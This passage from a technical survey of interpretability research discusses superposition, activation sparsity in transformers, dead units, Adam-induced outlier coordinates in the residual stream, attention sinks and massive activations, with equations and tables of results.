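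*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) replaces the artificial correlations with those of internet text. Each input is a list of ones and zeros that records which words occur in a passage, and the network has to compress it. When words are correlated, interference between their directions can be helpful, whereas in the standard account it is only noise that the ReLU has to remove. Suppose the directions of two words are 60 degrees apart and both outputs have a bias of −0.5. When both words are present, each output is correctly $1 + 0.5 - 0.5 = 1$. When only one is present, the output for the absent word is correctly $0.5 - 0.5 = 0$, but the output for the present word is 0.5, which is too low. This error is rare if the words nearly always occur together.

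These arrangements grouped related words into clusters and formed circular patterns, both of which researchers have also observed in language models. They were more common in networks trained with weight decay. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) also found that changing the weight decay affects how much superposition a small network uses. In its experiments with 1,000 features of unequal frequency, networks represented the more frequent features better.

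Correlation is different from joint occurrence. Two independent features that are each active half the time have zero correlation but occur together on a quarter of inputs, and in the two-feature example the loss from sharing depends on how often that happens. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) draws the same distinction for sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rebuild another network's activations from a few active entries. In its theory, an entry comes to represent several features because they are often active together, whether or not they are correlated. In Elhage and colleagues' networks, by contrast, frequent joint activity increases the loss from sharing.

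### The features are put in by hand

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the true features in advance. In Elhage and colleagues' main experiments, each feature has its own input coordinate, and the network is trained to reconstruct all of them. The input stands for the activations of an imagined larger network in which each neuron represents one feature. The experiments show how a narrow network would store such features if they existed, but they can't show whether a trained language model has a definite list of features or how rare those features are.

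Elhage and colleagues found it hard even to define a feature for real networks. They tentatively define it as a property of the input that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to, and they acknowledge that this definition is slightly circular.

Small models do help in testing interpretability methods, because the right answer is known. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), for instance, tests its method for splitting a network's weights into simple parts on the same compression model, where the correct parts are the columns of $W$. But success on such a test doesn't guarantee success on a network whose features are correlated, vary continuously or don't form a list.

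The evidence linking these results to real networks is indirect. Elhage and colleagues point out that the image classifier InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, as their model predicts if features become rarer with depth. It is plausible that they do, since floppy ears are less common than edges, but Elhage and colleagues did not measure how often the features occur. Polysemantic neurons alone also can't show that a layer has too few dimensions for its features, because features can share a neuron by chance. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* argues that a collection of neuron labels cannot show that a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, because showing this would require recovering more features than dimensions.

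## Activation sparsity measured in trained transformers

Researchers don't know the true list of features in a large trained network, but they can count its active units. They have done this mostly in *transformers*, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector for each token. Attention layers pass information between tokens. They alternate with *multilayer perceptron* (MLP) blocks, which process each token's vector separately. Most measurements of activation sparsity are of the hidden units in these blocks.

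### What counts as an inactive unit

An MLP block with $d$ hidden units computes

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \sigma(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i,$$

where $x$ is the token's vector, and $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the input and output weights of unit $i$. If $\sigma$ is a ReLU, an inactive unit outputs exactly zero and adds nothing to the block's output, so counting the active units needs no threshold.

Many later transformers use smoother functions, such as GELU and SiLU, which approach zero for very negative sums without reaching it. SiLU, for example, is $t/(1+e^{-t})$, which is about −0.03 at $t = -5$. Activations are almost never exactly zero with these functions, so researchers have to decide how close to zero an activation must be to count as inactive.

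Most current language models go a step further and use *SwiGLU* blocks, which *Prox* (2026) describes as the most widely adopted gated design. Each hidden unit takes two different weighted sums of the input, $u_i$ and $g_i$, and its activation is

$$a_i = u_i \cdot \mathrm{SiLU}(g_i).$$

The second factor is the *gate*. A small gate doesn't guarantee a small activation. A unit with a gate of 0.1 and $u_i = 20$ has an activation of 2, while a unit with a gate of 1 and $u_i = 0.5$ has an activation of only 0.5. In *SGA-Sparse* (2026), 85% of the units in Llama-3.2-3B were switched off for each token, without retraining. Accuracy was 9.8 percentage points higher when the units to keep were chosen by the size of $u_i$ than when they were chosen by the size of the gate.

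### The share of active units in ReLU transformers

*The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You and colleagues, 2023) measured activation sparsity in T5, a language model, and ViT, an image classifier, both with ReLU units. Each MLP block in the standard size of T5 has 3,072 hidden units. About half are active before training, because random weights give positive and negative sums equally often. After training, a token activated an average of 2.7% of the units, or about 83 per block, with individual layers ranging from 1.1% to 12.0%. The average in ViT was 6.3%.

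The first few and last few layers tended to be denser than the middle ones. The share of active neurons was almost the same on training text and new text, and training ViT on an image set ten times larger hardly changed it.

Larger models had a lower share of active units. When Li and colleagues varied only the depth of T5, many middle layers of the 32-layer version had less than 1% of their units active, while no layer of the shallower versions fell below 1%. When they varied only the width, wider versions had more active units per token, but these made up a smaller share of the total.

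### Random labels, random images and unlimited data

Natural images and text contain regularities that a sparse code might exploit. To test whether these regularities cause the sparsity, Li and colleagues trained ViT on data without them.

One set of runs used random labels for 50%, 70% or all of the images. The share of active units fell as the proportion of random labels rose to 70%. With entirely random labels, the early layers were sparser than normal and the later layers denser, but the share of active units stayed below 10% in every layer. It also stayed below 10% in every layer in another run that kept the labels but replaced each image with random pixels.

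A network with enough parameters can memorise random data, and memorising might itself require sparse activity. The last control prevented memorisation by generating new random images with new random labels throughout training, so the network never saw the same pair twice. The pixels carried no information about the label, so the best a classifier could do was ignore them. The middle layers were clearly denser than normal, with roughly 10–20% of neurons active, but this is still far below the 50% in an untrained network.

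So the data affect how sparse the activations are, but activations can be sparse even when the data have no meaningful structure. A low share of active units is therefore no evidence that the units represent separate causes. This is compatible with the experiments on non-Gaussian images, in which the data determined whether a filter became localised, because those experiments concerned what a unit responds to, while the ViT controls concern how often it responds.

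### The gradient at the start of training

Li and colleagues suggest that the sparsity comes from the training dynamics, and they prove a result about the very first step. Consider the last hidden layer of a network, with weighted sums $p_i$ and output $f = \sum_j v_j\,\sigma(p_j)$. With a squared-error loss and a target $y$, the gradient for an active unit $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial p_i} = v_i \cdot (f - y).$$

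At the start, the output weights $v_i$ are random, average zero and have nothing to do with the target. The term $v_i \cdot y$ then averages to zero, and so do the products of $v_i$ with other units' output weights. Only the unit's own contribution remains:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial p_i}\right] = p_i\,\mathbb{E}\left[\|v_i\|^2\right] > 0.$$

Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it lowers $p_i$ on average. An active unit with random output weights adds noise to the output, and turning the unit down is the quickest way to reduce the loss. Because all inputs share the unit's weights, turning it down on some inputs can push it below zero on others. The theorem also covers cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers.

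The derivation's only assumption about the labels is that they are independent of the output weights, which fits the random-label results. It covers only the last hidden layer, and only the first training step, because the output weights depend on the labels after that. The evidence for the rest of training is that the share of active units in every layer of T5 kept falling for a while and then levelled off.

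### Flat minima and robustness to perturbation

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2023) looked for an explanation of activation sparsity that applies to deep networks throughout training, in *A Theoretical Explanation of Activation Sparsity through Flat Minima and Adversarial Robustness*. A minimum of the loss is *flat* if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, and many researchers believe that the noise in SGD drives networks towards flat minima. An inactive ReLU unit contributes to flatness because a small change to its input weights leaves its output at zero.

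A later paper from the same group, Peng, Zhang and colleagues' *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima* (2026), turns the idea into an equation. For a single token, the gradient of the loss with respect to an active unit's input weights is $g_i x$, where $g_i$ is the gradient with respect to the unit's activation. For an inactive unit it is zero. Adding up the squared lengths over units and averaging over the training data gives

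$$\text{average number of active units} = \frac{S}{\mathbb{E}\left[\|x\|^2 g_i^2 \,\middle|\, \text{unit } i \text{ active}\right]},$$

where $S$ is the average squared length of the full gradient for the block's input weights. With cross-entropy loss, $S$ equals a standard measure of the loss's curvature plus a correction term, so a low $S$ goes with a flat minimum. In a transformer, the equation holds if $S$ is computed as though each token had its own copy of the weights.

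The equation needs few assumptions because it is essentially an identity. It holds for any ReLU network, sparse or dense, so it can't explain by itself why training makes activations sparse. In the 2026 paper, Peng and colleagues therefore tracked the numerator and denominator while training ViT on two image sets. The numerator rose, so the loss became less flat by this measure, but the denominator rose faster. In a made-up example, if the numerator $S$ doubles from 30 to 60 while the denominator goes from 0.1 to 0.4, the number of active units falls from 300 to 150. The researchers acknowledge that they have no theoretical explanation for why the numerator and denominator change this way. The measurements are consistent with larger gradients on active units mattering at least as much as flatness.

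The 2023 argument goes further than the identity but assumes more. Its version for transformers requires noise on the weights during training, such as dropout. It also has to rule out other ways a network could become robust. The network could shrink its weights, but Peng and colleagues set this aside because earlier work found that weights tend to grow. Gradients could also line up with directions that the weight matrix hardly transmits. Peng and colleagues argue against this with measurements in ViT and T5, where most of the relevant nonzero eigenvalues differed by no more than a factor of 100.

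Their most informative experiment separates zero activation from zero sensitivity, which always coincide in a ReLU unit. In the 2026 paper's version, the group replaced ViT's activation function with one that has a flat section at a height of either +1.6 or −1.6. On the flat section, a unit's output doesn't respond to small changes in its input, but its activation isn't zero. After training, at least 70% of the activations in most blocks lay on the flat section, whichever height was used. This counts against the idea that training simply lowers activations, at least for functions other than the ReLU. The runs also included extra trainable biases meant to strengthen the effect, so ordinary training might show it less clearly.

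The group also used the equation to design sparser networks, with a new activation function, extra biases and a minimum scale for each block's input. These changes reduced the share of active units in ViT on new ImageNet images from 8.7% to 5.5%, and accuracy from 77.4% to 76.8%. In T5, the share of active units fell from 30% to 18%. The unmodified T5's 30% is about ten times the share Li and colleagues reported for a T5 of the same standard size. Both groups trained for 100,000 steps, so the length of training doesn't explain the difference.

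### Training with noisy inputs

Noise plays a more direct role in *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise* (Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2023). The main experiments train a network with one hidden layer of 10,000 ReLU units to remove Gaussian noise from its input. The input is either a small photograph or a list of 256 numbers that another network has computed from such a photograph, with noise added to every entry.

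Suppose the noise in a unit's weighted sum has standard deviation 1. If the sum without noise is 3, nearly all of the noise passes through the ReLU, and the mean squared error in the unit's activation is about 1. If the sum is 0, the ReLU blocks half of the noise and the error is 0.5. At −3, the error is 0.0002. The sum without noise should therefore be well above zero when the unit is needed for an image and well below zero otherwise.

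Enlarging the weights doesn't help, because it enlarges the noise by the same factor. Instead, the unit's weights can match a distinctive pattern, with a negative bias that keeps the unit inactive when the pattern is absent. Two units with similar weights also receive similar noise, so their errors add up. It therefore helps if different units respond to different patterns.

The trained networks behaved as this reasoning predicts. As the noise increased, up to a limit, the biases became more negative and fewer units were active on each image. When trained on raw pixels, many units learned edge filters like those learned by sparse coding, though the loss did not penalize activity. Bricken and colleagues also tried the standard small-noise approximation, which replaces the noise with a penalty on how strongly the output responds to the input. That penalty produced neither sparsity nor edge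 filters, so the effect seems to depend on noise large enough to switch units on and off.

The main limitation is that standard training doesn't include this noise, which researchers add by hand. The noise that SGD itself produces may have a similar effect on how often units are active, but this is still a conjecture. Of the explanations here, only training with noisy inputs also explains why units would specialise in different patterns.

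### Current gated language models

In a gated model, researchers measure sparsity by removing small activations and checking whether the model still works. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) uses a rule called *top-p*, which keeps each token's largest activations until their absolute values add up to a fraction $p$ of the total, and sets the others to zero. For example, if the activations are 8, −4, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the absolute values total 16. At $p = 0.75$ the kept values must add up to 12, so the rule keeps the 8 and the −4 and removes the other four, for a sparsity of 67%.

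Lowering $p$ removes more activations and eventually harms the model. The *critical sparsity* is the largest share of activations that can be removed while the model keeps at least 99% of its original accuracy, averaged here over nine question-answering and language tasks. The table gives the critical sparsity of MLP hidden units in models before and after *instruction tuning*, which is further training to follow requests.

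| Model | Hidden units per block | Critical sparsity, base model | Critical sparsity, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B | 6,912 | 50% | 50% |
| Gemma3-4B | 10,240 | 59% | 63% |
| Gemma3-12B | 15,360 | 69% | 79% |
| Gemma3-27B | 21,504 | 74% | 84% |
| Llama3.2-1B | 8,192 | 44% | 45% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 8,192 | 50% | 58% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 14,336 | 52% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4,864 | 47% | 44% |
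| Qwen2.5-3B | 11,008 | 71% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18,944 | 61% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13,824 | 72% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 27,648 | 66% | 69% |

Critical sparsity rises with model size in Gemma and Llama, and less regularly in Qwen, whose width and depth don't increase together. The number of units that must be kept per token in each block also rises, from about 3,400 in Gemma3-1B to about 5,600 in Gemma3-27B. Instruction tuning raised critical sparsity in the larger Gemma and Llama models but lowered it in several Qwen models.

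The 3% of active units in T5 isn't directly comparable with the figures for these models, which look much denser. It counts every positive activation, however small, and T5 might work just as well without many of them. Szatkowski and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds on sparsity, since a rule adapted to each layer might remove more activations. Critical sparsity varied considerably from task to task, so an average over nine tasks may not apply to other tasks.

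Many large models now use a *mixture of experts*, which replaces each MLP block with many smaller ones, called experts, and sends each token to only a few. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a token uses 8 of the 128 experts in a layer. This sparsity is part of the design, but Szatkowski and colleagues also found critical sparsity inside the chosen experts, at a level at least comparable to that of ordinary models.

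Changing the activation function can also restore exact zeros. *Stochastic activations* (2025) reports that a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 80% zeros after being switched from SiLU to ReLU and trained some more, but was no longer competitive. Choosing randomly between the two functions during training, before the final switch to ReLU, gave high sparsity with competitive performance.

### Rarely active units and dead units

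These percentages all describe population sparsity, so they don't show how many of the inactive units are *dead*, meaning that they never respond to any token. Bricken and colleagues point out that a network that is sparse only because most of its units are dead is a smaller, dense network. They found no dead units in their noise-trained networks, whereas an L1 penalty on activity often leaves many.

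Li and colleagues measured how often the units in the first layer of T5 were active across 409,600 tokens. About 93.5% of the units were active on less than 10% of tokens, a few were active on around half, and every unit was active at least once. They report similar behaviour in the other layers.

*Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* (Wild and Anderson, 2024) reports a different pattern in a six-layer language model with 32,768 hidden units per block. Wild and Anderson counted the units active on a single token and those active at least once in a batch of 8,192 tokens.

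| Layer | Active on an average token | Active at least once in the batch | Average activity of the units in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.1% | 13.3% | 31% of tokens |
| Second | 6.8% | 79.3% | 9% of tokens |
| Last | 3.0% | 95.6% | 3% of tokens |

The last column is the first percentage divided by the second. The first and last layers have nearly the same population sparsity, but units in use in the first layer are active about ten times as often as those in the last.

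A unit that stays silent throughout a batch of 8,192 tokens may not be dead. A unit that responds to one token in 100,000 would be silent in 92% of such batches. But the batch size can't explain the contrast with T5, where 99% of first-layer units were active on more than 1% of tokens and would almost certainly activate in a batch that size. The two models do seem to differ. Wild and Anderson found that the share of first-layer units in use depended on the learning rate, ranging from 13% to 37% across four rates.

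One experiment tested whether silent units still mattered by permanently switching off every unit that was silent in one batch, about 30% of the total, after 50,000 of the model's million training steps. The final accuracy didn't change detectably, but performance collapsed when the same number of randomly chosen units were switched off instead. Earlier in training, a silent unit can still recover, and in the last layer 12% of the units were silent in the first batch but active by the end.

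In this model, few units went silent during the first 8,000 steps, which included the peak learning rate, and many did afterwards. This is evidence against the usual explanation for dead units, that one unusually large update pushes a unit so far below zero that no input activates it again, because such updates should be most common when the learning rate is highest. Wild and Anderson also trained a new model with only as many units per layer as the first had used. A similar fraction of its units went unused and it performed substantially worse, so the silent units in the first model weren't simply surplus.

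Gated models can have a related problem. *Stochastic activations* found that a large fraction of the rows in one MLP weight matrix had less than a thousandth of the average length. A unit with such weights hardly responds to any input, so under a threshold it counts as inactive on nearly every token.

### Why efficiency studies do not test interpretability

Most of these numbers come from work on reducing the computation models need, since a program can skip the multiplications for an inactive unit. Szatkowski and colleagues put the practical speed-up at about 1.3 to 1.5 times. For this purpose, it matters only whether the model gives nearly the same answers without a unit, not what the unit responds to.

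Removing small activations can work even when the code isn't sparse in any interesting sense. If a vector's entries are independent draws from a Gaussian, the top-p rule at $p = 0.8$ removes half of them, but that half holds only 7% of the vector's squared length. A critical sparsity of 50%, as in the smaller models, is therefore hard to distinguish from what a dense Gaussian code might allow. Values of 75% or 85% are harder to get this way, because removing that many entries from a Gaussian vector would remove about 28% or 45% of its squared length.

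Szatkowski and colleagues also applied the rule to the input vectors of the MLP blocks, which haven't passed through an activation function. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, 43% of the entries in these vectors could be removed, about the same share as for the gates. So a vector can have many small entries that can be discarded even if it hasn't passed through an activation function.

The accuracy criterion also misses rare features. If an activation matters only for an unusual topic, removing it will hardly change the average score on nine standard tasks, but explaining the model's behaviour on that topic would still require it.

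Even an exact count of zeros is little help in interpreting neurons, since polysemantic neurons like those in Elhage and colleagues' small models can also be inactive on most inputs. Based on how often units were active, Wild and Anderson hypothesize that the later layers of their model may represent tokens by which units are on, while the first layer relies more on graded values. Testing this would require looking at which tokens activate each unit and whether those tokens have anything in common.

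## Outlier coordinates and the Adam optimiser

An MLP block applies its nonlinearity to each hidden unit separately, so the units differ from arbitrary directions in the same space. The *residual stream*, the running vector that every layer of a transformer reads from and adds to, has no such nonlinearity, so in theory its coordinates should be no more special than any other directions. In practice, a few of them have values far larger than the rest. Much of the cause seems to be Adam, the optimiser used to train most language models.

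### Why the coordinates should be arbitrary

Let $h$ be the residual vector for one token, with $d$ coordinates. A layer reads $h$ through a matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ and adds its result back through a matrix $W_{\text{out}}$. Choose any rotation $R$ and replace

$$h \to Rh, \qquad W_{\text{in}} \to W_{\text{in}}R^\top, \qquad W_{\text{out}} \to R\,W_{\text{out}}.$$

The layer now receives $W_{\text{in}}R^\top R h$, which equals $W_{\text{in}}h$ because $R^\top R$ is the identity. If we change every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream in this way, the network computes the same function with different coordinates.

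SGD preserves this symmetry. If the starting weights are Gaussian, a rotated start is as likely as the original. Rotating the network rotates its gradient and, as with the linear hidden layers discussed earlier, leaves the weight decay penalty unchanged. A trained network and its rotated copies are therefore equally likely results. Each feature should be spread over all the coordinates, contributing about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its size to each. By this argument, the residual stream shouldn't have a *privileged* basis, meaning one whose axes differ statistically from randomly chosen directions.

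One small exception is that most transformers rescale the stream's vector before passing it to a layer. *Layer normalisation* subtracts the mean of the coordinates, divides by their standard deviation and multiplies each coordinate by its own learned scale, so it depends slightly on the choice of axes.

### Outliers in a 200-million-parameter model

Tim Dettmers found that certain coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates. They counted any value with magnitude above 6 as an outlier and ran the model on 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens. In a typical layer, 20–60 coordinates produced outliers.

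To avoid relying on a threshold, they also computed the kurtosis of the 1,280 coordinates in each token's vector and averaged it over many tokens. Without a privileged basis, the result should be 3, the kurtosis of a Gaussian, because the coordinates of a random direction in a high-dimensional space behave like draws from a Gaussian, and so do sums of such directions. The actual values were far above 3, but fell to almost exactly 3 when they applied a fixed random rotation to the same vectors.

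One large coordinate can greatly increase the kurtosis across a vector's coordinates. For example, if 1,279 coordinates are standard normal and the last one is 20, the kurtosis is about 74. A random rotation spreads the outlier across all the coordinates, typically adding only about $20/\sqrt{1280} \approx 0.56$ to each, and the kurtosis returns to about 3. Multiplying all the coordinates by the same factor does not change this kurtosis, though such a factor can make every direction heavy-tailed over inputs.

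### What the rotation experiments ruled out

Elhage and colleagues first replaced layer normalisation with a version that has a single learned scale and doesn't subtract the mean, so that it works the same way however the basis is rotated. The model performed as well as before, and its coordinates were, if anything, slightly more heavy-tailed.

Rounding was another possible cause. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, and adding a small number to a large one loses some of the small number's digits, so it might help to keep large values in separate coordinates. But rotating the trained model's weights changed its loss by much less than the differences between training runs with different random seeds.

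Rounding could still matter during training, so the researchers trained two more models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. In the *shared-rotation* model, every layer applied the same rotation when reading from the stream and its inverse when writing back, so all the layers' weights worked in one basis that differed from the stream's. In the *independent-rotations* model, every read and every write used a different rotation.

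Both models reached essentially the same loss as the original, and both had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3 in the stream. In the shared-rotation model, however, the vectors still had heavy tails when measured after the rotation, in the basis where the layers' weights operate. In the independent-rotations model, the vectors measured this way had only small tails, mostly in early layers. So the outliers align with the axes in which the weights are stored, and they become large only when the layers share those axes.

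Elhage and colleagues concluded that Adam was the most likely cause because it was the strongest remaining operation that depends on the axes. They did not test this directly or rule out another mechanism.

### How Adam breaks the symmetry

For each weight, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of its gradient and a running average $v$ of its squared gradient. It then changes the weight by

$$-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\varepsilon},$$

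where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant. A weight with consistently small gradients gets nearly the same step size as one with consistently large gradients.

If two weights have gradient $(12, 5)$, then in the first step $m/\sqrt{v}$ is 1 for both after Adam's usual correction for starting the averages at zero. Adam therefore moves along the diagonal, about 22 degrees away from the direction of steepest descent. If we rotate the coordinates so that the same gradient becomes $(13, 0)$, Adam moves exactly along the direction of steepest descent. SGD would make the same move in both coordinate systems.

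This shows that Adam can treat the axes differently from other directions, but not why a few coordinates become huge. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, offer part of an explanation, using saved checkpoints of the language model Pythia-410m. They compared two effects on the weights that write to a large coordinate: the loss pushes them to grow, and weight decay shrinks them. Measured by the raw gradient, the push was about $10^{-4}$ of the weights' size, well below the decay rate of $10^{-2}$. After division by $\sqrt{v}$, the push exceeded the decay rate for the large coordinates as a group and was near zero for random ones. A gradient that is small but persistent has a small $v$, so Adam amplifies it. The measurements don't explain why some large coordinates later collapse and others survive.

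### Training the same model with Adam and with SGD

A 2024 comparison cited in *S²D* (Chavan, Lele and colleagues, 2026) changed only the optimiser. Researchers trained a 12-million-parameter transformer on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with SGD with momentum, which steps along a running average of the gradient. Excess kurtosis over coordinates rose above 100 with Adam and stayed at about 0 with SGD. The two models reached the same loss, but SGD needed about 16 times as many steps. This is good evidence about a very small model, but such long SGD runs would be extremely expensive at the scale of current language models, so it remains unclear how much of the effect in those models has other causes.

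In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) ran a similar comparison on models with 130 million parameters. They added *OrthoAdam*, an optimiser that rotates each gradient with a fixed random matrix, applies Adam's formula to the rotated gradient and rotates the resulting step back. It keeps Adam's adaptive steps but computes them in a basis unrelated to the one in which the weights are stored. All the models below used normalisation with a single learned scale and *softmax-1*, a modified attention formula that lets a layer attend to nothing. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.

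| Optimiser | Kurtosis over coordinates | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp (keeps $v$ but not $m$) | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum, trained 8 times longer | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum, trained 8 times longer | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |

RMSProp's result suggests that the division by $\sqrt{v}$ causes the outliers, since RMSProp and Adam both use it and SGD does not. OrthoAdam's result is more informative about practical training than SGD's, because OrthoAdam needed no extra steps and reached a perplexity close to Adam's.

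But OrthoAdam did not prevent outliers by itself. Models trained with it had a kurtosis of 323 with the standard attention formula and 381 with a separate learned scale for each coordinate, compared with 230 for Adam in an otherwise identical model. Elhage and colleagues had found that removing the separate scales doesn't prevent outliers under Adam. Kaul and colleagues' results suggest that keeping them can allow outliers even when Adam's averages use another basis. Adam is therefore a major cause of outliers, but not the only one.

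### Removing outliers without losing accuracy

Outliers are a practical problem because engineers often store activations with few bits to save memory and time. A single huge value widens the range those bits have to cover, so most ordinary values are rounded to the same few levels. Several groups have therefore tried to prevent or shrink outliers, and their results are also evidence about whether models need them.

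He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, varied both the architecture and the optimiser. They computed each coordinate's root-mean-square activation over many inputs. They then took the kurtosis of these values across coordinates, without subtracting the mean. This kurtosis is 1 when all coordinates are equally large and approaches $d$, the number of coordinates, when a single one dominates.

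The *Outlier Protected* block does not normalise the residual stream. It compensates by scaling down what each layer adds to the stream and by limiting how sharply attention can focus on a single token. In 7-billion-parameter models trained on 6 billion tokens, kurtosis averaged over layers rose above 600 with standard blocks but peaked below 10 with the new blocks, at about the same loss.

Lowering the learning rate and raising Adam's $\varepsilon$ each reduced outliers. When $\varepsilon$ is much larger than $\sqrt{v}$, Adam's step is roughly proportional to $m$, as in SGD with momentum. At 7 billion parameters, raising $\varepsilon$ from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-5}$ brought the peak kurtosis below 10 even with standard blocks, but it slowed training considerably. In smaller models, an optimiser called SOAP reduced outliers without slowing training in this way. It rotates the weights into axes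 computed from past gradients, applies Adam there and rotates back. Because changing either the blocks or the optimiser reduced outliers, He and colleagues suggest that extreme outliers come from an interaction between the two.

Chavan and colleagues tried to shrink outliers in models already trained with Adam. Their method, *selective spectral decay*, fine-tunes a model with a penalty on the largest singular values of a weight matrix, which measure how much the matrix can stretch an input. Standard weight decay penalises the squares of all singular values, while the new penalty uses the cubes of at most three per matrix. The penalty applies only where those singular values account for at least 95% of an outlier's size. The table gives the effect of each intervention.

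| Intervention | Outliers, before → after | Performance, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Kaul and colleagues: OrthoAdam and softmax-1, GPT-2 with 1.4 billion parameters | Kurtosis 352 → 3.0 (all tokens but the first) | Perplexity 13.4 → 13.3 |
| He and colleagues: AdamW → SOAP, 125 million parameters | Kurtosis 61.4 → 5.1 (their version) | Perplexity 15.40 → 14.80 |
| He and colleagues: standard → Outlier Protected blocks, both with SOAP | Kurtosis 5.1 → 1.2 (their version) | Perplexity 14.80 → 14.71 |
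| Chavan and colleagues: spectral decay, image model SigLIP2, one layer | Largest activation 1,166 → 615 | ImageNet accuracy 85.0% → 85.0% |
| Chavan and colleagues: spectral decay, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Not reported | Accuracy on maths problems 29.2% → 28.2% |

(AdamW, in the second row, is Adam with weight decay applied separately from the gradient.)

Chavan and colleagues argue that outliers are artefacts of the optimiser, but their evidence is weaker than that of the other two groups. They report the largest activations rather than kurtosis, and they measured them in the hidden layer of an MLP block, where the nonlinearity already makes the axes special. Accuracy was unchanged, but an activation of 615 is still an outlier, so this doesn't show that the model could do without outliers. They also found that outliers became more severe from CLIP to SigLIP to SigLIP2, three image models with the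 same architecture and progressively more training. These models differ in other ways too.

Changing the optimiser only for fine-tuning seems to do little. Chavan and colleagues got only minor benefits from Muon, an optimiser that adjusts each weight matrix as a whole. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compares Muon with Adam in fine-tuning on eight tasks. Muon gave lower activation kurtosis on four, slightly higher on two and about the same on two. But changing the optimiser from the start of training appears to work at a larger scale. McClendon and colleagues cite a 2025 project by Park and colleagues, who replaced Adam and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens without the usual outliers.

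### Attention sinks

The most extreme outliers occur on particular tokens, usually the first one in a text, and are related to how attention works. Each attention layer has several *heads*. For each token, a head distributes a total weight of 1 over that token and the ones before it. The weight on token $i$ is given by the *softmax*, $e^{x_i}/\sum_j e^{x_j}$, where $x_i$ is the token's score. When none of these tokens is relevant to the head, the weights still have to add up to 1, so much of the weight goes to a token with little content, called an *attention sink*. This is usually the first token because it is the only one that every token can attend to.

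Kaul and colleagues found that the first token received 52% of all attention in GPT2-Medium. Their softmax-1 adds 1 to the denominator, so the attention weights can sum to less than 1. In a smaller model, this cut the first token's share of attention from 46% to 4%. When they kept the standard softmax and let the first ten tokens attend to one another freely, the fifth token became the sink, which supports the visibility explanation.

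In a fully trained GPT-2 with 130 million parameters, OrthoAdam mainly reduced kurtosis on tokens after the first, while softmax-1 reduced it only on the first. Without either change, kurtosis was 515 on the first token and 142 on the others. Softmax-1 alone lowered it to 175 on the first token but left it at 144 on the others. OrthoAdam alone lowered it to 20 on the others but left it at 446 on the first token. Together, they lowered it to 10 on the first token and 7 on the others. In a Llama-style model of the same size, OrthoAdam alone made almost no difference on any token, but the two changes together again removed nearly all outliers.

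### How massive activations form

Researchers call the extreme values on these few tokens *massive activations*. A common definition, from a 2024 paper by Sun and others, requires a value above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how they arise in Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks add the huge values to the stream, and these stay there until late blocks cancel them by adding values of opposite sign. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also reports that massive activations appear abruptly in a single layer.

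In Llama 2 7B, a gated MLP block creates them. On the affected tokens its SiLU function is close to a straight line, so the output is approximately quadratic in the input. For the outlier coordinates, one direction $s$ dominates, and coordinate $k$ of the output is roughly

$$\lambda_k\,(s \cdot \tilde{h})^2,$$

where $\tilde{h}$ is the normalised input and $\lambda_k$ a large constant. Twice the alignment with $s$ gives four times the output. The outlier coordinates share almost the same $s$, which is why they become large together and in nearly fixed proportions. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention acts on it as the same linear map in every text and steers it towards $s$. In the seven models tested, at least 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first.

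Normalisation then makes the huge values nearly constant. Suppose a vector has 4,096 coordinates, one equal to 2,000 and the rest of typical size 1. Dividing by the root mean square, about 31, turns the large value into 64 and the others into about 0.03. If the large value were 4,000, it would still become 64. Later layers therefore receive almost the same vector whichever token came first, and attention heads can learn to attend to it by default.

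Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, changing one thing at a time, to test which parts of this process are necessary. The sink ratio measures how common attention sinks are.

| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Second normalisation, at each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| An S-shaped function on each coordinate instead of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
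| A gate on each attention head, computed from the current vector | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Loss computed only at positions from 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

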